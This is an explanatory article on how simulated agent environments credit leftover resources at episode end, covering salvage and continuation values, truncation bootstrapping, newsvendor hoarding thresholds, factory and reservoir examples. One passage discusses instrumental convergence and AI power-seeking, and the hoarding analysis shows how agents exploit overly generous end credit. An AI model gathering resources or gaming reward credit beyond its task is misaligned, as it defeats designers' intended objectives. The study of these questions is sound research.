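# How agent environments value resources left over when an episode ends

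## What does it mean to value what an agent still holds when an episode stops?

Researchers train and test AI agents in simulated worlds, and nearly every simulation has to stop. When it does, the agent may still hold unused money, stock, tools or energy, and the designer has to decide how much these leftovers count. Any value the designer adds for them, whether to the agent's score or to the numbers it learns from, is *end-of-episode credit*.

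Suppose a program runs a small shop for thirty simulated days, buying umbrellas at 6 and selling them at 10, and the simulation ends with 40 umbrellas on the shelves. They are worth nothing if no customer will ever come in again, 240 if the supplier takes them back at cost, and perhaps 400 if the shop opens again the next morning and it rains. Each figure depends on a different assumption about day thirty-one, which the simulation does not cover.

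*Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) describes a simulated electronics factory for testing language-model agents, with ready-made scenarios that run for 52 periods. Profit is final cash minus starting cash, plus the money customers still owe and a fixed price per unit (a *salvage value*) for stock in the warehouse. Work in progress counts for nothing, so a component that would have added to profit in the warehouse adds nothing if it is still being assembled when the episode ends. An agent that knows this rule has a reason not to start products that won't be finished in time.

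### The vocabulary and the objective

The standard terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) defines them. The *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, here the shopkeeping program. The *environment* is everything outside the agent, such as customers, suppliers, weather and the shelves. The *state* describes the situation, including everything from the past that still matters. For the shop, it would include the cash, the stock and probably the date. After each action the environment returns a *reward*, a single number such as the day's takings less the day's costs.

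An *episode* is one run from start to stop, and the *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in it. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The *return* from a given step is the sum of the discounted rewards from that step onwards. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and a *value function* gives the expected return from starting in each state and following a given policy.

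With these pieces in place, the decision about leftovers comes down to one extra term. The agent's task is to find the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \;+\; \gamma^{T} h(s_T)\right]$$

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, r is the reward, and 𝔼 is the average over all random outcomes. The sum is what the agent earns while the episode runs. The function h gives the end-of-episode credit for the final state. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this form and calls h the "terminal value", while Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, call it a "terminal reward or scrap value".

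Discounting already implies an assumption about leftover resources. Puterman and Chan point out that a discounted total over an endless run equals the undiscounted total over a run that stops at random, with a chance of 1 − γ after every step. At γ = 0.99, the chance is 1% per step and the average run lasts 100 steps. On this reading, the agent loses whatever it holds when the run stops, so even an agent with no fixed horizon has some reason to limit its stock.

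### Five treatments of leftovers

The simplest choice is zero credit, which sets h to 0 for every final state. Woodward (2024), in *End points and transversality conditions*, works out what this does in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time. If the final holding can take any value and nothing counts after T, then under the best plan one more unit at T must add nothing to the total. Otherwise, ending with slightly more or slightly less would have been better. The shop may still have stock left on day 30, for example because demand collapsed on day 28 after it bought umbrellas it expected to sell. But it has no reason to buy an umbrella that it does not expect to sell by day 30.

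A salvage value replaces the zero with a price per unit. The best plan then, as Woodward shows, balances the worth of one more unit inside the horizon against its worth outside. For the shop this means marking umbrellas down on the last afternoon until selling one more brings in no more than the salvage value, and keeping the rest. Designers often set the price low. In one of the small test factories that Wodecki and colleagues describe, a leftover monitor counts for 2, well below the 6 that it costs to make. (How high the price can go before an agent does best by simply piling things up is a matter of arithmetic, and depends on purchase and storage costs as well.)

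A bonus is a reward that the designer adds to encourage the agent to hold resources at the end, such as 50 points for finishing with a full shelf. It isn't based on a resale price or forecast, so its size need not reflect how useful the stock would be to anyone.

The *continuation value* is what the leftovers would earn if the episode went on under a given policy. It depends on the policy as well as the goods, since 40 umbrellas are worth a good deal to a competent shopkeeper and nothing to one who never opens the shop. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026), which uses costs where the shop example uses rewards, states that a planner with the exact continuation value of the best policy can look only a few steps ahead, or even one, and find the same solution as a planner with an infinite horizon. This requires the same discount factor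 throughout and no constraints beyond the cut-off. Designers rarely have the exact value, so they compute or learn an estimate.

The last option leaves h unchanged and constrains the final holding. In Woodward's example, a rental car must be returned after three days with five gallons in the tank. Planners of hydroelectric systems use the same kind of constraint. The model in *Optimal Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning Addressing Short-Term Constraints* (2019) requires every reservoir to finish at its starting level, because the model has no estimate of future costs and would otherwise drain all the water by the end of the horizon to avoid running thermal plants. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) describes two of the treatments. The operator can either meet a hard end-of-day storage target or use a "water value",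 an estimate of the future net revenue from one more unit of stored water.

A water value lets the operator run the reservoir down on a day when electricity is expensive enough, which a hard target forbids. If the target is only a minimum, the operator gets no credit for water left above it at the end.

### Termination and truncation

Whether zero is a sensible choice depends on why the episode stopped. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a widely used software library for building environments, distinguishes two kinds of ending. *Termination* means the task itself has ended because the agent has won, lost or otherwise reached a state after which it can earn nothing. *Truncation* means somebody has cut off a task that could have continued, typically because computing time is limited.

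After termination, the continuation value is zero because no further rewards follow. After truncation, zero is wrong because the agent could have kept earning rewards, and a zero would treat the time limit as a true ending. The usual remedy is *bootstrapping*, which uses the agent's own estimate of future reward in place of rewards not yet observed. In the simplest case, the training target for the last step is r after termination and r + γv(s′) after truncation, where v(s′) is the agent's current estimate for the state it just reached. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast routines for training, follows the same convention.

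This difference affects how the agent behaves. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) placed an agent on a small grid with two goals worth 50 and 20, gave it a reward of -1 for every move, and stopped each episode after three steps. When the three steps were the whole task and the agent could see how many remained, it learned to walk to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise to stand still. It learned to head for the goal worth 50 when the limit was only a cut-off and it bootstrapped from the last state.

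They found something similar with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by moving forward. Under a true time limit, it learned to fling itself forward at the end and fall over, a "photo finish". With bootstrapping at the cut-off, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, even though its training episodes lasted only 200. If nothing follows the episode, the robot is right to fling itself forward, just as the shop is right to sell its last umbrella at any price.

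All this requires that the agent can tell how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues show that without a clock, an agent cannot distinguish states that differ only in the remaining time, so it gives them the same estimated value. A shop with 40 umbrellas on day 3 is in a very different position from one with 40 on day 29, but an agent that cannot see the date has to treat them alike, so it may go on restocking until the last evening.

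An environment can give credit at the end of an episode even when the continuation value after termination is zero. In *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, the environment gives the reward h once, in the final state, and then moves the agent to a state where every later reward is zero. A liquidator who buys the umbrellas on closing day fits this model. If the episode is truncated instead, adding a salvage value and then bootstrapping from a state in which the umbrellas are still on the shelf counts them twice.

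Bootstrapping changes what the agent learns from, but an evaluator may still count only the rewards received by step T. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car. If the end of the last lap is a termination, the car can cross the line in a state that would lead to a crash a moment later. If it is a truncation, the car learns to drive as though the race went on, which is safer but earns less reward over the set number of laps. Similarly, a shop agent trained for an open-ended future would look mediocre on a thirty-day score that gives no credit for what is left over, because it would have kept its shelves stocked for customers the evaluator never simulates.

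### Two meanings of "terminal"

Control theorists and reinforcement learning researchers use "terminal" for the end of an episode, as in terminal state or terminal reward. In philosophy, a terminal value, or final goal, is an end that the agent values for its own sake (Tarsney, 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). Its opposite is *instrumental value*, the worth a thing has because it helps to obtain something else.

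So "the agent places terminal value on its stock" can mean that umbrellas count in h, or that the agent wants umbrellas regardless of use. Either can be true without the other. A designer may credit umbrellas at the end only as a stand-in for later sales, and an agent might in principle want umbrellas for their own sake in an environment that never credited them. It is safer to use "terminal" only for the end of an episode and "valued for its own sake" for the other meaning.

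The philosophical sense matters here because of instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, help an agent achieve almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) inferred from this in *The Superintelligent Will* that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those intermediate goals, whatever their final goals are.

That inference is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would be useful for many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. Tarsney, writing about power in particular, finds some truth in the thesis but thinks it may predict little without some knowledge of the agent's final goals. Such disagreement makes experiments attractive.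 One could put an agent in a simulated world, reward it for something other than resources, and see whether it gathers them anyway.

Bostrom notes that the value of resources depends on what they can be used for. If an episode gives no credit for leftover resources, they have no use at the last step. An agent that gathers resources purely as a means should therefore stop before the end, once too few steps remain to make gathering more worthwhile. In a short test, such an agent may accumulate almost nothing, even if it would accumulate a great deal in an open-ended setting.

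Adding credit for leftover resources makes late accumulation sensible again, but it also rewards the agent for holding things. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess agent should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, since otherwise it might find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game. Under a salvage value, a shop agent that finishes with full shelves may have stocked up to serve customers, or because leftover stock earns reward. The final stock count looks the same either way, so an experimenter would have to vary the credit and the usefulness of the stock separately to tell the two explanations apart. A continuation value has this problem least because it rewards only expected usefulness, but an estimate that is too high will still reward holding umbrellas that no customer would have bought.

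## How large must the credit be before hoarding pays?

Take an agent that can buy a machine for 10. The machine yields 3 in every period after the purchase, a payment later counts as much as a payment now, and every machine the agent still owns when the episode stops adds a salvage value s to its score. If n periods remain after the purchase, the machine brings in 3n during the episode and s at the end. Buying therefore pays when

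$$3n + s > 10$$

When s = 0, the agent should buy only with four or more periods left, because three periods bring in 9, which is less than the price of 10, and four bring in 12. When s = 5, two periods are enough (6 + 5 = 11). When s = 11, the agent should buy even at the last step, because the purchase turns 10 of cash into 11 of score, although the machine will never produce anything.

Hoarding means acquiring or keeping more of a resource than its remaining uses can justify. If nothing follows the episode, a machine with n periods left is worth 3n, so buying one for 10 with three or fewer periods left is hoarding. With three periods left, any credit above 1, a tenth of the purchase price, makes the purchase profitable. The credit must exceed 4 with two periods left, 7 with one, and 10 at the last step.

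Below 10, though, the damage is limited. Suppose the workshop has enough work for two machines and a third would stand idle. At s = 5 the idle machine loses 5, so the agent stops at two. At s = 11 every idle machine gains 1, so an agent with 1,000 in cash at the last step would buy 100 machines and score 1,100. Only its budget limits how many it buys. If the environment also bought machines back at 11 during the episode, the agent could spend the same cash repeatedly.

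Storage costs delay this kind of hoarding but don't prevent it. If an idle machine costs 0.5 per period to keep, then at s = 11 a machine bought with four periods left loses 1 (11 − 10 − 2), while one bought at the last step still gains 1. The agent would buy the machines it has work for early on and the idle ones at the end.

The same calculation applies to keeping machines. Suppose a buyer offers 7 for a used machine when one period is left. Without a credit, the machine is worth 3 to the agent, so the agent should sell. With a credit of s = 5, it is worth 8, so the agent should keep it. A credit can therefore leave an agent with many machines at the end of an episode even if it never buys any late.

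### Accurate credit and last-step buying

Buying at the last step looks like a clear sign that the credit is too high, but it isn't always one. Suppose that the machine lasts forever and that the episode ends by truncation, so the workshop could have gone on operating. An endless run of 3s adds up to infinity, so this version needs a discount factor, say 0.9. At the moment of purchase the machine is then worth

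$$3\,(0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = \frac{3 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 27$$

An agent that receives this continuation value as its credit will buy at the last step, at a much better margin than at s = 11. An observer who saw only the purchases could not tell the two cases apart.

The accurate credit also keeps the agent's choice from depending on the time left. Without credit, a machine bought with n periods left is worth 27(1 − 0.9ⁿ), or 9.3 for four periods and 11.1 for five, so the agent stops buying once fewer than five remain. If the agent also gets credit for the 27 that the machine is still worth at the cut-off, discounted over n periods, the total is 27 whatever n is, so the agent makes the same choice in every period. A designer should want this when the time limit is only a convenience.

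But a machine is worth 27 only if there is work for it. If the workshop can use only two machines, two are worth 54 and so are three. If the designer credits 27 for every machine, the salvage value is nearly three times what a machine costs, and the agent will spend all its cash on machines. Continuation value depends on the whole holding and reduces to a fixed price per unit only in special cases.

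Wear also lowers the machine's value. If its yield falls by a tenth each period, a new machine is worth about 14.2 and one used for four periods about 9.3, so a flat credit based on new machines overvalues old ones.

### Ordering before demand is known

The machine's yield was certain, so the agent could work out exactly how many it needed. A shop can rarely do this, because it orders umbrellas without knowing whether it will rain. It has to accept some leftovers to avoid running out. Deciding how many are too many requires a rule for how much to stock under uncertainty.

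Operations researchers use the *newsvendor model* for this question, named after a street seller who decides in the morning how many papers to buy. The seller orders once at cost c per unit, sells at price p while customers keep coming, and gets s for each unit left over.

Now consider the last unit in an order of size q. Let F(q) be the probability that demand turns out below q. With probability 1 − F(q) a customer buys the unit, and the seller gains p − c. With probability F(q) it stays on the shelf, and the seller loses c − s. *Quantum Monte Carlo methods for Newsvendor problem with Multiple Unreliable Suppliers* (2024) calls p − c the "underage" cost, the profit missed on a unit too few, and c − s the "overage" cost, the loss on a unit too many. Adding the unit pays as long as

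$$(p-c)\,(1-F(q)) > (c-s)\,F(q)$$

As q grows, a leftover becomes more likely, so the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The best order q* is the point where they meet:

$$F(q^*) = \frac{p-c}{(p-c)+(c-s)} = \frac{p-c}{p-s}$$

The seller should order up to the quantile of demand given by the ratio. A ratio of 0.4 means ordering the amount that demand stays below 40% of the time. The salvage value appears only in the denominator, and raising it pushes the ratio towards 1.

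For the umbrella shop, p is 10 and c is 6. If demand over the season is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the ratio directly determines how many umbrellas to order. The last column of the table gives the shop's average profit if the designer credits leftovers at s but they are worthless.

| Salvage value | Order | Average sales | Average leftovers | Average profit if leftovers are worthless |
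|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 80 |
| 3 | 57 | 41 | 16 | 65 |
| 5 | 80 | 48 | 32 | 0 |
| 5.9 | 98 | 50 | 48 | −86 |

The order grows faster as the credit approaches the cost. Raising the credit from 0 to 3 adds 17 umbrellas, and raising it from 5 to 5.9 adds another 18, of which the shop sells about two on average. A credit of 5 eliminates all the real profit, even though it is a sixth below what the umbrellas cost.

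At s = 6 the ratio is 4/4, so the shop should order enough to cover the highest possible demand. Ordering more would neither gain nor lose money, since each umbrella beyond the hundredth costs 6 and returns 6. At s = 6.5 the ratio is 4/3.5, or about 1.14, which has no matching quantile because a probability can't exceed 1. Every extra umbrella now earns at least 0.5 whether or not a customer buys it, so there is no limit to how many the shop should order.

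*Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) uses price notation that makes the reason easy to see. Let m be the markup and d the seller's loss on each leftover, both as shares of cost. The ratio then becomes m/(m + d). Only the loss d limits the order, so nothing limits it when d = 0. The paper assumes that d is positive, as newsvendor models normally do.

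### Salvage values taken from past sales

That assumption can fail by accident. *Implementation of the Newsvendor Model with Clearance Pricing* (Cachon and Kök, 2007) studies firms that estimate salvage value from what earlier leftovers sold for. One example is Sport Obermeyer, a maker of ski clothing whose leftovers sold at an average loss of 8% of the price. That percentage depends on how much the firm had ordered. If it had ordered twice as much, it would have had more parkas to clear, at deeper discounts.

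In Cachon and Kök's model, the seller picks a clearance price after seeing how much stock remains. The seller then estimates the salvage value as the average revenue per leftover unit, orders according to the newsvendor rule, and observes a new average. Cachon and Kök proved that there is exactly one point where the estimate equals the new average, and that the order there is larger than the most profitable one. When they simulated the cycle of estimating and ordering, it always settled at that point.

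Suppose ten leftover umbrellas sell for 5 each, while eleven sell for only 4.80 each. The average price is 4.80, but the eleventh umbrella adds 2.80, because it raises total takings from 50 to 52.80. A firm that uses the average to decide whether to order one more umbrella will order too many.

The error is hard for the firm to notice because the order is optimal given the salvage value, and the salvage value matches the firm's records. Cachon and Kök also found many cases in which a firm that started from the most profitable order would measure a salvage value above the purchase cost. The newsvendor model then, in their words, "foolishly recommends ordering an unlimited quantity".

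They tried two other estimates: the price of the last unit, and total clearance revenue divided by total leftovers. They proved that using the price of the last unit also leads to over-ordering. Dividing the totals led to over-ordering in every scenario they reported, though they could construct exceptions. The estimate that works is the extra revenue from one more leftover unit, minus the revenue lost by lowering the price on all the others. With this estimate, the most profitable order is the only one at which the estimate matches the outcome.

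A salvage price that falls as leftovers pile up gives the same result only if demand in the clearance sale is unrelated to demand during the season. Cachon and Kök compare two sellers with 99 units left. One ordered 100 and sold a single unit, while the other ordered 10,100 and sold 10,001. Leftovers of a failed product and a popular one should be valued differently, but a schedule based only on the number of leftovers gives both the same value. In the objective given earlier, h therefore needs to depend on the demand the agent has seen as well as on the stock.

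Some of this does not apply to simulated environments. If the environment pays a fixed price for every leftover unit, that price is correct by definition, and an agent that stocks up has understood the rules. A problem arises when a designer copies a resale price from real data, because that price came from firms with modest leftovers and the agent may hold fifty times as many.

Cachon and Kök add that setting the salvage value too high does more harm in the newsvendor model than setting it too low. The same is true of the umbrella shop, where raising the credit by 0.9 from s = 5 adds 18 umbrellas to the order and lowering it by 0.9 removes 12.

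### Credit above cost in a simulated factory

Under the newsvendor rule, the credit for leftover stock should never exceed its cost. Two of the planning programs that Wodecki and colleagues supply with their factory simulator credit it at more than that, and an experiment from November 2026 shows why this can help and what its drawbacks are. The programs are conventional optimisers, not language models. Each period, they plan a few periods ahead, carry out the first step, then plan again. They differ only in the credit they give stock left at the end of the planning window, which is 1.01 times its replacement cost in "rolling" and 1.20 times in "buffered rolling".

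These credits are capped at the quantity the program expects the factory to use after the window, which keeps them from producing unlimited orders. The cap makes them a rough continuation value, since a chip the factory will need next month saves it from buying one then. The credits also exist only inside the plan. When the run ends, the final score counts a leftover chip at 0.1, compared with a purchase cost of 0.5.

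The test factory runs for ten periods and can sell four monitors in each. A monitor contains two circuit boards, and each board contains two chips. Each monitor sells for 50 and costs 7 to make and ship, and each missed sale carries a penalty of 10. In periods 3 to 6 the factory cannot buy chips. The programs learn about the stoppage either when it begins or two periods ahead, in period 1.

Without the warning, both programs deliver 24 of the 40 monitors and earn 919.17. With the warning, the program using the 1.01 credit delivers 28 and earns 1130.96, while the one using 1.20 delivers all 40 and earns 1732.43. The higher credit led the program to buy enough chips before the stoppage.

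It also led to buying too many. A third program, which plans all the way to the end of the run and uses the real salvage values there, also delivers 40 monitors but earns 1766.08. It spends 56 on chips, where the program with the 1.20 credit spends 96. At 0.5 per chip that is 112 chips against 192. The factory starts with parts and finished monitors equivalent to 48 chips, and 40 monitors need 160, so 112 is exactly what it has to buy. The other 80 chips are still there at the end, and the score credits them with 8 in total. After the extra storage charges, the surplus costs 33.66. (Wodecki and colleagues point out that these two programs differ in how far ahead they plan as well as in how they value stock, so the credit alone may not explain the whole gap.)

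Storage costs probably explain most of why a credit of 1.01 fell so far short. Keeping a chip costs about 0.46% of its replacement cost per period, which uses up a 1% margin in just over two periods. When the researchers lowered the storage rate to 0.2% or less, the same program delivered all 40 monitors, but at rates of 1% and above it still delivered only 28. They tested only a handful of rates and warn that these do not identify a general threshold.

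With storage at 0.2%, the researchers took the planning problem from period 2 and changed only the multiplier. At 1.01, the program scored buying 176 chips 0.672 higher than buying 32. At 1.00, it scored buying 32 chips 0.768 higher. The factory uses 16 chips per period at full sales, so a change of one percentage point in the credit moved the better of these two purchases from eleven periods' worth of chips to two. This result covers a single planning state, and the researchers did not rerun the whole ten periods with the multiplier at 1.00.

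They also found a case in which a large stock only looked like foresight. With free storage and no warning of the stoppage, the program with the 1.01 credit bought 80 chips in period 2, just before the stoppage, and went on to deliver all 40 monitors. When the researchers solved the same planning problem again, buying 16 chips and buying 80 had exactly the same value, 1081.44, so the program had picked one of two tied plans. When they replaced the purchase with 16 chips and let the program continue as before, deliveries fell to 24 and profit fell from 1768 to 920. If a credit leaves an agent indifferent between a small stock and a large one, the amount it holds is very weak evidence of what it is trying to do.

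In this factory, too small a credit cost much more than too large a one. The program with the 1.01 credit finished about 635 behind the one that planned to the end, while the surplus chips cost 34. Cachon and Kök found the reverse, and the difference comes from the prices. Each missing monitor costs 43 in lost profit and 10 in penalties, but each unwanted chip costs only 0.4 plus storage. With expensive parts and thin margins, the extra chips could easily have been the bigger mistake. The factory is also a constructed example with fixed, fully predictable demand, and its storage charges do not come from industrial data.

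### Water in a reservoir

Operators of hydroelectric plants face the same choice every day, and they have tried most of the possible answers. Unlike the umbrella shop, they have a physical limit on how much they can store. If the credit for stored water is too high, the operator holds water back until the reservoir is full and the excess spills over.

The simplest method is a fixed price per unit of water. *Daily Generation Scheduling* (2022) applies one to each reservoir's final content minus its initial content. Subtracting the initial content changes the reported total but doesn't affect any decision, because the operator can't change the starting amount. If limits on flow and storage don't bind, the operator does best by releasing water in the hours when its electricity sells for more than the credit and keeping it in the others.

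*Large-scale hydropower models in StochasticPrograms.jl* (2021) describes how a wrong price for stored water distorts a producer's decisions. The producer has already promised to deliver electricity the next day. If the water value is high, the best plan may be to generate nothing, buy the promised electricity on the balancing market (where producers settle differences between promises and deliveries) and save the water. If that high value is a mistake, the producer pays for other people's electricity in order to hoard water. If the value is low, it may be best to generate more than promised and sell the excess on the same market. The model derives the water value from a week-long planning problem instead of using a single fixed price, and the value of one more unit falls or stays level as the reservoirs fill.

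In *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling*, Flamm, Eichler and colleagues (2019) set the price of leftover water by multiplying the electricity a unit of water could generate at its starting height by the average electricity price over the planning period. Water in the upper of their two reservoirs is worth more because it can pass through two turbines on its way down. They tested this on a simulated system over 20 days, using Swiss market prices from January 2017.

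The method is easy to apply, but an average price can be too low or too high. An operator with water to spare would wait to sell it in the expensive hours, which makes the water worth more than the credit. But the average comes from the days inside the plan, and the water may be worth less if melting snow fills every reservoir in the region soon afterwards.

The credit can also encourage late accumulation, as it did with the machine. The turbines in the test system can run backwards as pumps, with 90% efficiency in each direction, so a megawatt-hour spent on pumping returns about 0.81 megawatt-hours later. If the average price is 50, pumping on the last night improves the score whenever electricity costs less than about 40.5. Whether that is sensible storage or hoarding depends on the next day's price, and the average from the previous 20 days is only a guess at that price.

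*A Carryover Storage Valuation Framework for Medium-Term Cascaded Hydropower Planning* (2024) instead values carried-over water by the most electricity it could help generate in the following period, given the expected inflow and a penalty for spilling. Each reservoir first holds its water and then releases it at a steady rate, and the model optimizes the holding time and release rate. The resulting value will tend to be too high if the actual operators generate less than this maximum. It is also measured in megawatt-hours rather than money, so a megawatt-hour at three in the morning counts as much as one on a winter evening.

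Requiring the reservoir to end at its starting level still puts an implicit price on the leftover water. In simple models, a fixed final level has the same effect as a credit at whatever price would make the operator choose that level. That price can be very high in a dry year, because the operator has to refill the reservoir while electricity is scarce, and close to zero in a wet year, because the operator has to use all the extra water even if keeping some would be wiser.

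*Optimal Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning Addressing Short-Term Constraints* applies the rule over each simulated year, and over each simulated day for batteries. Its model plans each possible year separately, as though the operator knew that year's rainfall in advance. The paper says this simplified treatment of large reservoirs has an optimistic bias, but that the results are good enough for deciding which power plants to build.

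The reservoir can also run down despite the rule. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* tested the rule on data from Portland General Electric, an American utility that plans to end each day at the storage level where it began. The test paired the utility's reservoirs with wind and solar power. When wind and solar produced less than forecast, the plant had to release extra water to deliver the power it had promised, so the reservoirs ended the day below target. That lower level then became the next day's target. Over the 2023 water year (October 2022 to September 2023), storage had two long declines. It recovered from the first in January, but the second began in July and lasted until the year ended.

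The study compared this rule with two policies trained by reinforcement learning, one that set end-of-day storage targets and one that set water values. After penalties, the target policy earned $326.0 million, the company's rule $323.3 million and the water-value policy $309.7 million. Both learned policies had nearly the same revenue before penalties, but the water-value policy paid about twice as much for failing to deliver promised electricity. The study's explanation is that a price controls the final storage level only indirectly, so storage sometimes ended up far from the intended level.

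The targets beat the company's rule by 0.8% in a single test year, which is weak evidence that they are better. In two further tests with less wind and solar power, the company's rule came out ahead by 1.0% and 1.9%, but it also released more water. The comparison counts a year's revenue and gives no credit for water left in the reservoirs on the last day, so some of that lead may come from using water that the company would have needed the following year.

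## Can the value of leftovers be learned instead of set by hand?

Hydropower operators value stored water with formulas based on, for example, an average electricity price or the most energy the water could generate. An agent that learns by trial and error already estimates how much reward it can still collect from each state, so the designer can instead use that estimate as the credit for whatever the agent holds at the cut-off.

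### Why the true continuation value leaves behaviour unchanged

Take a task that never ends, and let V*(s) be the most discounted reward that any policy can expect to earn from state s. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s')\right]$$

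The best action in a given state maximizes the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

If the task stops after T steps and the final state is credited with h = V*, the agent's best actions and the values of its states are the same as in the unending task, provided that the discount factor stays the same and the state includes everything that matters for the future. One step from the end, the agent picks the action with the highest expected r + γh(s′). Because h = V*, this is the calculation on the right of the Bellman equation, so the agent picks the same action as in the unending task and its current state is worth V*(s). Two steps from the end, the next state is therefore worth V*, so the agent faces the same calculation, and the argument repeats back to the first step.

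If every episode has the same length, the credit h can differ from V* by the same constant in every final state without changing any decision, because the agent collects the constant whatever it does. Only differences between final states matter, such as how much more a shop with 40 umbrellas is worth than an empty one.

Errors in those differences do the most harm near the end of an episode. If h is wrong by at most ε, the value of a plan made k steps before the cut-off is wrong by at most γᵏε. At γ = 0.99, this bound is less than 1% of ε when 500 steps remain and 99% of ε when one step remains. An agent with a bad end value may therefore behave sensibly for most of a long episode, then start hoarding or selling everything in the last few steps.

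Pardo and colleagues use a version of the equation for a fixed policy π. The value of a state under π equals the expected reward up to the cut-off plus the discounted value of the final state under π. If a designer uses the final state's value under π as the credit and π is a poor policy, the agent plans its T steps as though a poor manager will take over the shop afterwards.

### The two training targets

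During training, the agent has only an estimate v̂ of these values. After each step, the training algorithm moves the estimate for the current state towards a target. The target is r if the episode terminates at that step and r + γv̂(s′) otherwise, including when the episode is truncated.

If the deadline is part of the task, the target at the deadline is also r, and the estimate takes the remaining time as an extra input. With k steps left, the target for an ordinary step is r + γv̂(s′, k − 1).

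In 2018, Pardo and colleagues introduced bootstrapping at truncation, which they called *partial-episode bootstrapping*. They noted that planners in optimal control had long accounted for the remaining time, but reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked it, even in popular benchmarks.

Ignoring the rule can lead an agent to turn down good investments. The machine that costs 10 and yields 3 per period has a continuation value of 27 at a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose an agent that can't observe the time remaining owns this machine throughout its five-period training episodes, and the algorithm treats every cut-off as a true ending. One target in five then omits the machine's future value, so the estimate settles where v = 0.9 × (3 + 0.8v), which is about 9.6. Since that is below the price, the agent will refuse to buy the machine. Bootstrapping at the cut-off replaces the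 0.8 with 1, which raises the estimate to 27.

### The time-limit experiments

The simplest task that Pardo and colleagues describe, the Last Moment problem, has two states. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, which gives a reward of -1 per step. With a true deadline, the best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump, which leaves no time for the penalties. An agent that can't observe the time left can't learn this plan if the episode lasts more than one step, so its best option is to always stay in A.

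The trap works like a debt, and zero credit at the end cancels the agent's debts along with its assets. If the time limit is only a cut-off and γ is 0.99, being in B is worth −100. Jumping then earns 1 but loses 99 in discounted future reward, so an agent that bootstraps should never jump. A designer who worries only about wasted stock could easily miss that zero credit also encourages an agent to borrow just before the episode ends.

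In the grid with goals worth 50 and 20, an agent with neither a clock nor bootstrapping always walked towards the nearest goal, even when it had no time to reach it. This behaviour is wrong for both the three-step task and the open-ended one.

The reason lies in how its estimates mix. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. For cells further away, Pardo and colleagues calculate that two-thirds of the updates include the value of the next cell and one-third, those at the time limit, do not. By their formula, a cell two moves from the larger goal gets about 31 and one four moves away about 12. Without a time limit the true values are about 47.5 and 44.6. The estimates are high enough to keep the agent walking but fall too steeply with distance to draw it past the goal worth 20. (Methods that learn only from complete episode totals avoid this leakage of value, though without a clock they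 still can't solve the Last Moment problem.)

In another task, a car waits in a slow queue nine places from an exit, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% risk of a crash, which ends the episode. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to adjust how much risk it took to the time and distance left. Agents without a clock learned fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking that varied with the random seed.

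The same thing happened with simulated robots. Hopper, the one-legged robot, dived forward at a true deadline only when it could see the time. Without a clock, and with no discounting, it sometimes learned to stay in place and collect the small reward for remaining upright. When the goal was a robot that could keep going, bootstrapping at the cut-off clearly outperformed the same algorithm without it, even when the version without it trained on much longer episodes. The researchers also trained an agent to push a cube to a series of targets in 50-step episodes, usually enough time to reach one target. When tested over 1,000 steps, the agent trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the one trained without it.

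Time limits also affect algorithms that store past steps in a memory and learn from them repeatedly. As the agent improves, it runs into the time limit in different places, so old records of where episodes ended become misleading. Other researchers had found that a larger memory badly hurt learning in a grid task. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this harm, then almost eliminated it by bootstrapping at the time limit.

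In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found a similar benefit with a different training algorithm and physics simulator. They ran each comparison ten times, and the improvement was clearest for the two robots that most readily reached the time limit. That fits the explanation, since a robot that always falls over early never reaches the limit.

### What current software does

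Bootstrapping at truncation is now the usual practice. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it standard for algorithms that reuse stored experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks the difference between termination and truncation as the most consequential implementation detail. Gymnasium reports the two separately, while its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly distinguish them. Towers and colleagues explain that Gymnasium also applies a default wrapper that truncates episodes after a set number of steps.

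Not every library distinguishes an episode that ends from one that is cut off. *rl-triton* notes that PufferLib 3.0.0, a library built for very fast training, has a single "done" flag and no way to supply a value at a cut-off. If a designer connects a shop simulation to such a library without adjusting for this, leftovers get zero credit by default.

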